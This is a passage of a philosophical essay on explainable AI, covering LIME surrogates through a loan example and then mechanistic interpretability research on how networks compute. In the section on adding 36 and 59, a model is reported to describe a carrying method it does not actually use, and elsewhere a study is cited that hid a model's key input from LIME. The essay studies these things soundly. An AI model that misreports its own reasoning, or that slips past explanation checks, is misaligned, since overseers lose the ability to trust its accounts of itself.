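| 0.9 | 2.9 | 2.61 |
| 0.9 | 3.1 | 2.79 |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 3.19 |
| 1.1 | 3.1 | 3.41 |

Raising x by 0.2 raises the score by 0.6 on average, so the multiplier for x is 3. Raising y by 0.2 raises the score by 0.2 on average, so the multiplier for y is 1. The best-fitting linear formula is 3x + y − 3.

LIME would use many random copies instead of four chosen ones, and its result depends partly on which copies it draws. Without the third copy in the table, for example, the formula would be 3.1x + 0.9y − 2.79. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking this kind of uncertainty.

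The surrogate is very accurate near Rosa's application. For a debt of $12,000 at 3.1%, or (1.2, 3.1), it gives 3.7, and the true score is 3.72. It can be badly wrong for applications far from hers. For a debt of $30,000 at 1%, or (3, 1), it gives 7, but the true score is 3, the same as Rosa's.

The true score differs from the surrogate's by (x − 1)(y − 3). This difference is zero if only the debt or only the rate changes, however large the change. The surrogate is wrong only when both change, because it adds two effects that the bank's model multiplies.

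### The rationalization objection

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that explanations of this kind "must be wrong", a phrase that Sullivan (2024) quotes in *SIDEs*. Rudin concluded that people should stop using opaque models for high-stakes decisions and use models that are simple enough to understand directly. Boris Babic and colleagues added that surrogates give people only "ersatz understanding", because the reasons they offer need not be the ones behind the output. Fleisher calls this the rationalization objection, and puts what he considers its best version in four steps:

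1. A surrogate doesn't compute the same function as the complex model.
2. It sometimes gives a different output.
3. If both of these are true of a surrogate, it probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding of the complex model.
4. So surrogates don't provide a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher grants the first two steps. A simple surrogate that always agreed with the complex model would be just as accurate, and nobody would need the complex one. Rudin could reply that complex models are often unnecessary already, since simple ones do about as well on many tasks. Fleisher agrees that there is a strong reason to use the simple model in those cases, but many developers think complex models are considerably more accurate at tasks such as translation and image recognition.

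A surrogate's use of different steps from the original model needn't matter by itself, though critics also object to this. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, points out that a computer can calculate a factorial, such as 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, by two different procedures. A climate scientist whose model includes factorials doesn't need to know which procedure it uses. Similarly, Rosa could learn what score would follow from a smaller debt without learning how the bank's computer multiplies. The disagreements in outputs are more serious for her because they can give her the wrong answer.

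### Testing the comparison with science

Fleisher rejects the third step of the objection. The ideal gas law also misdescribes how its target works and sometimes predicts the wrong result, yet people learn a lot about gases from it. He adapts his account of understanding mainly from Potochnik, and argues that LIME's distortions have three benefits that idealizations also have in science.

One benefit is simplicity. Rosa could work out 3x + y − 3 on paper, and she could do the same with a surrogate for an enormous neural network. Fleisher admits that simplicity proves little by itself, since anyone can invent a simple but false model. He thinks it is evidence of a good idealization only if the model also has other merits, such as making useful predictions.

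A simple model also helps by showing which factors make little difference, which Fleisher calls flagging. The ideal gas law assumes no attraction between molecules, and physicists take this to mean that the attraction makes no important difference, not that it doesn't exist. Similarly, LIME greys out the parts of a picture that hardly affect the complex model's output.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. Suppose that Sam owes $10,000 at 0% interest. Near his application, the best linear surrogate is y, the interest rate, so his debt has a multiplier of zero. The size of his debt doesn't matter while his rate stays at 0%, but if he owed $30,000 at 2%, his score would be 6 and the surrogate would give 2. A physicist knows that molecular attraction starts to matter at high pressure, but if the bank tells Sam only that his debt made no difference, he has no reason to suspect that it would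 matter at another rate. He will mistake a simplification for a fact about the bank's model.

The last benefit, which Potochnik emphasizes, is a focus on the pattern that somebody cares about. LIME concentrates on small changes, which Fleisher thinks are the most useful ones for applicants to hear about because people are more likely to make them. In Rosa's case, for example, the surrogate correctly implies that repaying $1,000 would lower her score to 2.7, which is low enough to get the loan.

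Rosa's case is therefore a counterexample to the claim that an unfaithful surrogate can't teach anyone much. But it shows only that surrogates can succeed, and Fleisher claims little more than that. He grants that successful uses may be rare, partly because different methods often give conflicting explanations of the same output.

### Knowing where the surrogate fails

Sullivan agrees with Fleisher that falsehood alone isn't the problem, but she thinks he doesn't show that particular methods succeed as idealizations. She compares the ideal gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution from RIVM, the Dutch health institute. To save computing time, the model treated nitrogen from roads as if it spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. The institute later removed this assumption because it put too much of the blame on farmers.

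According to Sullivan, the gas law succeeds mainly because its users know enough physics to see where it idealizes. Many people who receive explanations of machine-learning models know nothing about how such models work. So she asks what an explanation is for, whether its distortions suit that purpose, whether it passes a suitable test, and whether its users understand its limits.

Sullivan considers several tests. A strict one requires the surrogate to give the same output as the complex model for every input. She cites a 2019 study in which the best method agreed with the complex model only about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. Another test applies to one decision at a time and requires the complex model to reach the same decision without the inputs that the surrogate treats as irrelevant.

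Sam's surrogate passes the second test, because his score is zero whatever he owes, but it fails the first. This supports Sullivan's suggestion that a method may have to pass both. She also cites work by Dylan Slack and colleagues, who hid from LIME the input that mattered most to a model's decisions. Sullivan concludes that LIME often fails as an idealization, at least if it is meant to isolate what made the difference to an output.

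The error of Rosa's surrogate is at most 0.1 if her debt stays within $2,000 of its present level and her rate within half a percentage point. Nobody has a simple formula like this for the error of a surrogate for a neural network, so engineers can only estimate it by running the network on more altered inputs. Even if the surrogate and the network agree on 95 of 100 inputs, a user still needs to know what the other five have in common.

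In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the philosopher Andrés Páez (2019) had already argued that a surrogate must be as faithful as possible and "absolutely transparent" about its limitations. Fleisher also accepts, in the abstract of his talk *Idealization and Explainable AI*, that a particular idealization suits a particular model and audience. So he and Sullivan disagree less about what a good surrogate needs than about how much one can conclude from LIME's resemblance to a scientific model.

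Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, argues that explanations can deceive people without anyone intending it, because of technical limitations, human biases and organizational priorities. Rosa's bank could mislead her just by not stating the range within which its explanation holds. Good presentation may make this worse, since Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) warn that people tend to put too much trust in explanations that follow the field's best practice.

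*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a paper on software that identifies fake reviews, describes a dilemma for designers. Explanations that are faithful to the model may be useless to people, and the ones people find helpful may have little to do with what the model did. A surrogate is a compromise between faithfulness and helpfulness, so a designer has to decide which inaccuracies a given user can tolerate.

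### Three questions about Rosa's surrogate

Potochnik's conditions help with that decision. They require that the complex model embody the pattern the surrogate displays, that this pattern bear on what the user wants to know, and that the surrogate's falsehoods be harmless for her purpose.

The bank's model does contain one pattern, which is that each extra $1,000 of debt adds 0.3 to Rosa's score at her interest rate. But it is harder to defend the kind of report LIME usually gives, that debt was the most important input. Debt has the larger multiplier only because x counts tens of thousands of dollars. If x counted thousands, debt's multiplier would be 0.3, and the interest rate would seem more important. Raising either input by 10% raises the score by 10%, so the two always matter equally in proportional terms. Anyone who ranks inputs by their multipliers has to justify a common scale for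 them first.

Whether the pattern is relevant, and whether the falsehood is harmless, depends on the question.

| Question | Answer from the surrogate | True answer | Is the falsehood harmless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa: would I get the loan if I repaid $1,000? | Yes (2.7) | Yes (2.7) | Yes |
| Rosa: would I get it if I owed $15,000 at 1.8% instead? | No (3.3) | Yes (2.7) | No |
| An auditor: does someone who owes $30,000 at 1% score worse than Rosa? | Yes (7 against 3) | No (both score 3) | No |
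| An engineer: does the effect of debt depend on the interest rate? | No | Yes | No |

The surrogate works well for one of Rosa's questions but badly for the other. If she relied on it, she would turn down a refinancing offer that would have got her the loan. So the bank can't decide in advance that a surrogate is good enough for applicants in general. It could avoid much of this problem by telling her that the explanation holds if she changes either her debt or her rate, but not if she makes large changes to both.

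### Explaining the whole model

Páez doubts that a person can understand a single decision without some understanding of the model that made it. He argues that someone who alters inputs and watches the outputs can only generalize from a few cases, whereas understanding requires working out what would happen under other conditions. He therefore thinks engineers should explain the whole model, and that this gives people objectual understanding of it. Traditional theories require explanations to be true. Páez thinks nobody can give a true explanation of an opaque model, so he proposes understanding as the goal instead.

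Rosa's question about refinancing supports Páez. Nothing in the formula 3x + y − 3 shows her that it becomes inaccurate when both inputs change, but if she knew that the bank multiplies them, she could answer any such question. Still, Páez goes too far when he says that local methods by themselves cannot provide understanding. Rosa can tell that she would have got the loan if she had owed $1,000 less, so by the standard Grimm applies to the boy whose house burned down, she has some understanding of why the bank refused her.

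In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez (2024) examines surrogates that stand in for a whole model and are simple enough for non-experts, such as short lists of rules and small decision trees. A decision tree uses the answers to a series of questions about an input to reach a result.

A surrogate for the whole model isn't automatically better. If applicants' debts and rates were spread evenly and independently between 0 and 4, the best linear surrogate for the bank's model would be 2x + 2y − 4. This rightly treats debt and interest alike, but it gives Rosa a score of 4 instead of 3. A short list of rules does better:

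- At 1% interest, the bank refuses people who owe $28,000 or more.
- At 2%, it refuses people who owe $14,000 or more.
- At 4%, it refuses people who owe $7,000 or more.

A reader can see from this list that doubling the interest rate halves the debt the bank will tolerate. The list leaves out most rates, but everything in it is true, and it shows this relationship, which neither linear formula does.

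Páez rejects Fleisher's view that surrogates are idealizations of a familiar kind. Scientists hope to remove some idealizations once they have better computers or mathematics, but if engineers removed all the simplifications from a surrogate, they would be left with the opaque model. Other idealizations, as Strevens describes them, distort only what makes no difference. Páez thinks surrogates don't fit this description either, because one model often has many equally accurate surrogates, which may use different inputs. He concludes that a surrogate's value lies in helping particular people use the complex model successfully.

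A model can have many surrogates without all of them being equally right about it. Suppose that income and rent always rise together in a bank's records. One surrogate might cite income and another rent, and both might predict the bank's decisions well. An engineer could find out which one the bank's model uses by changing the income on an application while leaving the rent unchanged. Scientists can rarely experiment on a climate or an economy so freely. An error about what makes a difference is therefore less excusable in a surrogate than in many scientific models.

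A simple model used to explain a complex one must also be judged by how closely it matches the complex model's outputs. One of Páez's examples is a checklist by Jongbin Jung and colleagues for deciding whether to release defendants before trial. It uses only a defendant's age and past failures to appear in court, and it performed about as well as an opaque model with 64 inputs. But Jung and colleagues fitted the checklist to court records, not to the opaque model's outputs. Two methods that are each right in 80% of cases can still disagree in up to 40%, so equal success doesn't make one an explanation of the other. The checklist is better evidence for Rudin's view that courts could use the simple model instead of the opaque one.

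Another of Páez's examples is a true surrogate. Osbert Bastani and colleagues extracted a decision tree from an opaque model that classified patients as at high or low risk of type 2 diabetes. They also found that people answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly with the tree than with a list of rules. Páez suggests that patients could use the tree to decide how to change their habits, since cholesterol and tobacco affect the classification.

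### From the model to the world

A faithful tree isn't enough to support that suggestion. The tree describes how a model classifies patients, but patients want to know what causes diabetes. The model uses diagnosis codes and prescriptions, so a patient who avoided doctors might look healthier in those records without being any healthier.

Sullivan calls this problem link uncertainty, meaning a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is about. She illustrates it mainly with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling placed two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and moved any coin if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. The board ended up segregated. Everyone could follow the model, but it showed only how segregation could arise. It couldn't explain why actual cities were segregated until researchers had evidence that people's preferences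 about their neighbours affect where they live.

Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to understanding the world through a model is link uncertainty, not the model's complexity. The bank's model illustrates half of this claim. Once Rosa learns that it multiplies debt by interest, she understands why the bank refused her. She doesn't yet understand whether she is likely to default, because nobody has shown her that people who pay more interest default more often.

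The same gap affects advice. Sullivan distinguishes explaining a decision from giving people recourse, or telling them what they could do to reverse it. Suppose Rosa repays $1,000, and her lender then raises her rate to 3.2% because she no longer qualifies for a discount. Her new score is 0.9 × 3.2 = 2.88, and the bank refuses her again. The surrogate gives 2.9 for these figures, so its small error didn't cause the refusal. The advice failed because it relied on her interest rate staying the same when her debt changed.

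Recourse can also conceal the reason for a decision. If a model rejected an applicant mainly because of her gender, advice about what she could change would leave that out. Sullivan thinks such advice can still be legitimate, as long as the bank makes clear that it is not explaining its decision.

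## Judging rival accounts of a network's inner workings

A surrogate stands in for a network without describing its inner workings. Mechanistic interpretability tries to describe them, and its researchers have an advantage over most scientists because they can read every weight in a network, rerun it exactly and change any part of it. Doctors who disagreed about ulcers could not see everything that happened in a stomach, or run the same illness twice. Several incompatible accounts of one network can still pass the same tests, so this access settles fewer disputes than one might expect, and coherence still matters in judging them.

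### How a language model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in 2024, to add 36 and 59. It answered 95. When they asked how it got this, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

The researchers also traced the steps inside the model. They describe these in terms of features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to something a person can name, such as a number's ending in 9. They found two paths running side by side:

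- **A rough path.** Features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92.
- **An exact path for the last digit.** Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5.

Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so a decent estimate and a last digit are enough to determine the answer. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. Neither path includes a step that carries a 1.

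The model's own explanation is consistent, each step leads to the next, and the result is correct, but it misdescribes how the model got the answer, much as the arson story misdescribes the fire. The explanation is partly right, since the model does seem to have memorized that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums in a different way. Its training didn't force its explanations to match its method.

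### Testing an explanation by intervening

A mechanistic explanation states which steps a network carries out and where in the network they happen. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that it always concerns a particular behaviour and a particular range of examples. Researchers test such an explanation by changing something inside the network. One of Lindsey and colleagues' simpler cases went as follows:

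1. They chose a behaviour. Given the start of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model supplies "Austin".
2. They proposed some steps. "Dallas" activates features for Texas, and these combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin".
3. They derived a prediction that could fail. If the Texas features matter, putting California features in their place should change the answer to "Sacramento".
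4. They made the change while the model was running, and left the sentence alone. They had found the California features by tracing a similar sentence about Oakland.
5. They looked at the answer, which was "Sacramento".

A test like this supports an explanation over a rival only if the rival predicts a different result. In one of the addition experiments, the model had to complete a citation to volume 36 of a journal, which meant adding 36 to 1959 to get the year 1995. When the researchers replaced the features for "6 plus 9" with those for "9 plus 9", the year became 1998. This shows that the last-digit features affect the answer, but it isn't evidence against carrying, because somebody adding 9 and 9 by the school method would also write an 8 and carry a 1.

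Swapping in "6 plus 0" while the model adds 36 and 59 would be more informative. The school method would then give 86, because nothing is carried. The traced account predicts 96, because the rough path would still give a sum near 92 and the last digit would be 6.

Anthropic's researchers do have another kind of evidence against carrying. Suppressing the last-digit path left the rough path mostly intact, and vice versa, whereas in the school method the tens digit depends on the ones column. They also got a result that neither account predicts. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9, but when they suppressed those for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, not the 92 that adding 6 to 6 would suggest.

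The tracing method leaves out a good deal. Lindsey and colleagues trace a replacement model, built from 30 million features, that only approximates the original. Where the two models differ, the researchers add "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also don't explain the model's attention, the part that moves information from one word to another, but take it as given. A trace may therefore show that information about the correct option reached the answer to a multiple-choice question, but not how the model identified that option. The researchers also discard the less important connections and group the remaining features by hand. They report that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the inputs they tried, and they drew the published cases from that quarter. The traced account of addition is therefore a simplification too, but it deserves more trust than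 the model's own account because researchers checked parts of it against the original model.

### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues investigated whether such tests single out one explanation. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute "exclusive or", which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The table shows more than one way to compute this.

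| Inputs | At least one is 1 | Both are 1 | Only the first is 1 | Only the second is 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | no | no | no | no | 0 |
| 0, 1 | yes | no | no | yes | 1 |
| 1, 0 | yes | no | yes | no | 1 |
| 1, 1 | yes | yes | no | no | 0 |

One procedure computes the second and third columns, and outputs 1 if the second is yes and the third is no. Another computes the fourth and fifth columns, and outputs 1 if either is yes. Both procedures give the same outputs, so only evidence from inside the network could show which one it uses.

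Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still give every right answer when the rest is removed, and then for logical steps that fit each circuit's activity. They found 85 circuits, with an average of about 536 such interpretations each. They also searched in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate procedures and looking for places in the network where interventions had exactly the effects that a procedure predicted. They found 159 matches, including some for each procedure.

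As the researchers increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had only one. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks.

These counts probably overstate how much the explanations conflict. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and its activity is their sum. If we draw a line between activity levels 0 and 1, the neuron indicates whether at least one input is 1. If we draw it between 1 and 2, the neuron indicates whether both are. Both descriptions are true, and they conflict only when somebody claims that the rest of the network uses one distinction and not the other.

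*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes an even simpler case. Two neurons, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Either neuron produces every right answer with the other switched off. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because the two are the same size. But forcing one neuron to 1 while the input is 0 does distinguish between the two circuits.

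| | Output for an ordinary input | Output with A forced to 1 | Output with B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network | Same as the input | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | Same as the input | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | Same as the input | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | Same as the input | 1 | 1 |

Only the last circuit always agrees with the network. A better test showed that two explanations were incomplete and a third was correct, so nobody had to ask which was most coherent. It isn't clear how often this will work, since many of Méloux and colleagues' explanations also passed intervention tests. They suggest a stricter standard that requires an explanation to account for the whole network and justify any omissions.

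Language models may have fewer rival explanations in some circumstances than in others. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examined already trained models from three families and tested every subset of the groups of neurons that a researcher would normally report. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

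### When the translation does the work

To test whether a network uses a proposed algorithm, researchers need a mapping that translates the network's activity into the algorithm's steps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if there is no limit on how complicated this mapping can be, it can match any algorithm that solves a task to any network that solves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that no layer of the network loses information about the input. Under those assumptions, passing the test with an unrestricted mapping is no evidence of which algorithm the network uses.

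Someone could translate a railway timetable into a detective story using a dictionary made up for the purpose, but the plot would come from the dictionary. Similarly, a flexible enough mapping can carry out the algorithm itself, using whatever information the network has kept about its input.

Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this on language models from the Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In a typical sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to somebody, and the model should supply "Juana". The proposed algorithm identifies the repeated name and picks the other. The researchers transplanted activity from one sentence into another and checked whether the answer changed as the algorithm predicted. With a complex mapping, the answers matched the algorithm's predictions 100% of the time, even in models whose weights were still random and which couldn't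 do the task.

Khalifa requires a belief to be safe, meaning that it could not easily have been false. If an untrained network also passes the test, a researcher who believes an explanation because a trained network passed would have believed it even if it were false, so the belief is not safe.

One obvious remedy is to allow only simple mappings. In the largest model, a linear mapping, which here can do little more than rotate the pattern of activity, came close to a perfect score only once training was complete. But this restriction assumes that networks store information in a linear way, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that they sometimes don't. The other obvious remedy is to test the mapping on new material. The score was low when the test sentences used names that the researchers hadn't used to fit the mapping. This remedy seems better because it doesn't assume anything about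 how the network stores information. A researcher can also combine the two, and try the whole procedure on an untrained network first.

### Disagreement in practice

Engineers faced a version of this problem before anyone could trace circuits in large models. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) examined methods such as LIME, which rate how much each part of an input influenced an output. Of the data scientists interviewed for the study, 84% said they had come across conflicting explanations in their daily work.

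Some of these conflicts may be only apparent. Two methods that rank Rosa's debt and interest rate differently might just be measuring them on different scales. Where the conflict is real, *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) reports that practitioners have little evidence about which explanation to trust. The paper proposes training models so that the methods agree more often. Agreement produced this way is poor evidence that the explanations are correct, because the models were trained to produce it. But the training could make the model itself easier to explain.

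Disagreement has since appeared among explanations of inner workings too. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tried 15,840 combinations of published analysis settings on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using a task like the one about Juana and Kristi. Of these, 7,561 yielded a circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file under the European Union's AI Act, which requires documentation of how high-risk systems reach decisions.

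Two combinations chosen at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, at 41.1%, was that many components concentrated in the early layers produced the behaviour. The next, at 28.5%, was that a few components concentrated in the late layers produced it. Differences in circuit size explained part of the disagreement, but 27.1% of pairs of same-size circuits still differed in location. The circuits were more stable than random ones of equal size, so they contain some information. Mahale studied only one model and one task, so larger models may behave differently.

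When the settings are left out, the two most common statements contradict each other, and an auditor who received both would not know where the behaviour came from. A defender could reply that different settings test different things. For instance, researchers can remove a component by setting its activity to zero or by replacing it with its average, and the component might matter in one case and not in the other. If so, each statement could be true once it included the settings. Mahale also found almost no correlation in how the circuits behaved, which counts against the idea that they are one mechanism under different descriptions.

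### Rivals and partial accounts

Potochnik's view makes sense of many differences between explanations of networks. Barez and colleagues describe six research orientations in mechanistic interpretability, which make different trade-offs between completeness, resources required and range of use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) observes that some researchers study single neurons and others study patterns spread over many, and that these approaches are compatible. An engineer who wants to prevent one bad output and a scientist who wants to know how the network learned to add need to know about different causal patterns.

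Explanations of how language models add show that it can be hard to tell a partial account from a rival one. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix and add them by manipulating it. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a module in the model Llama 3.1 8B that adds using circles. Both papers are about models other than Claude, so neither contradicts the traced account of how Claude adds.

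They might even describe the same process in more detail. If the ten digits are spaced evenly around a circle, 36 degrees apart, six is at 216 degrees and nine is at 324. Together they make 540 degrees, one full turn plus 180, which is the position of five. Some model's last-digit path could work by a rotation like this. But if one researcher claimed that Claude gets the last digit from a memorized table, and another claimed that it computes the digit each time by rotation, they would be answering the same question about the same step, and at least one of them would be wrong or incomplete.

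Potochnik's pluralism doesn't protect an explanation in that position, because she requires the phenomenon to embody the pattern. Méloux and colleagues cite her for this reason. They grant that explanations with different aims can coexist, but they hold the aim fixed so that the differences they find are harder to excuse.

A dispute about another kind of small network shows what adjustment and evidence can each contribute. Researchers trained networks to predict the result of doing one rearrangement of five objects after another. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) concluded that such a network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, a grid of numbers, and multiplies the matrices. Dashiell Stander and colleagues concluded that it sorts rearrangements into families, such as all those that move the second object to fourth place.

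In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both sides had made correct observations about individual neurons, but neither had worked out how the neurons combine. Their account implies both observations and explains why networks in the earlier results learned one type of matrix more often than another of the same size. The first type needs at least 25 neurons for a complete circuit, and the second needs 100.

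This looks like the kind of adjustment Elgin recommends. Wu and colleagues kept what was right in each account, dropped its claim to be complete, and could explain why it had seemed reasonable. But a well-adjusted account can still be false, so they also looked for a test. They wrote programs that use an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for a network without running it on all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements. A good explanation should allow a quick proof that the minimum accuracy is high.

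| | Average accuracy guaranteed for 100 networks | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Wu and colleagues' account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| The account based on families | 0% | not reported |

The average was 50.4% because the proof guaranteed nearly 100% for about half the networks and nothing for the rest. When Wu and colleagues inspected the failures, they found that many of those networks did not work as their account described. A guarantee of 0% is weaker evidence against the account based on families, because the problem may be how they turned that account into a proof.

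Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions that Stander and colleagues had used to support that account, on a network for which they knew it couldn't be right. The results again appeared to support it. This favours Khalifa's emphasis on evidence that can distinguish between explanations. Wu and colleagues formed a better hypothesis by combining the two accounts, but they needed a test to find out that it held for only about half the networks.

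Elgin can reply that these results, and those for untrained networks, give researchers reason to put less weight on a passed intervention test than they once did. They are revising a method because it fits badly with other things they have learned, which is how she thinks standards of evidence improve. Khalifa can accept this too, since scientists who compare explanations carefully must also consider whether their tests can distinguish between them.

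If two conflicting explanations pass every available test, Khalifa's approach gives no reason to choose either. This matters to somebody who wants to know which steps the network takes, though Méloux and colleagues suggest that it may not matter if the goal is only prediction or control. She shouldn't choose the more orderly explanation just because it is orderly, but she can use its connections to look for further tests. For example, Lindsey and colleagues found that the "6 plus 9" feature was also active in astronomical tables and lists of costs. Each new setting gave them another test that their interpretation of the feature could have failed.

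### Grading explanations by their virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose a more systematic way to choose between explanations of a network. They first require that an explanation be about the network itself, refer to real things inside it, give a step-by-step causal chain, and be testable. They then compare explanations by virtues drawn from four traditions in the philosophy of science. These include accuracy, consistency, simplicity, unification, success with new data, and being hard to vary, meaning that a small change would make the explanation worse. They regard these virtues as reliable signs of truth.

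The list is useful for finding neglected questions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that researchers usually study one circuit at a time and seldom ask how circuits for related tasks fit together. But the virtues closest to coherence are the least reliable guides to truth. The model's school method for adding 36 and 59 is perfectly consistent. Another virtue, co-explanation, measures how well an explanation E accounts for several observations together, beyond how well it accounts for each one separately:

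co-explanation = log [P(all the observations, given E) / product of P(each observation, given E)]

For two observations, this is the logarithm of Shogenji's measure of coherence, with every probability conditional on E. Suppose that one explanation gives each of two experimental results a probability of 0.5, and implies that they will occur together or not at all. Its ratio is 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 2. A better explanation gives each result a probability of 1. Its ratio is 1 / (1 × 1) = 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so it scores lower on co-explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat co-explanation as one component of accuracy, and the second explanation scores higher on accuracy as a whole. A researcher who counted co-explanation as a separate merit could therefore choose the worse explanation.

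It is more helpful to check whether an account succeeds with new data and whether it is hard to vary. Sutter and colleagues' complex mapping fails on unfamiliar names, and they could have fitted a similar mapping to a different algorithm. Khalifa could call these virtues redundant, since a careful comparison of explanations already includes them.

Simplicity is harder to assess. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that researchers haven't settled how to measure it. Explanations can rank differently depending on whether researchers count the things each one mentions, measure the length of its description, or find the shortest program that generates it. Méloux and colleagues found that they couldn't use simplicity to pick out a single explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected just because it needs one more neuron than a rival.

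In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, including Ayonrinde, judge an explanation only by its faithfulness and complexity. They propose rewriting a network as simpler parts without changing what it computes, and derive a condition under which a more compressed version guarantees a more concise explanation. Simplicity here gives a person a better chance of following the network, which is a more modest role than indicating truth, since both versions compute the same function.
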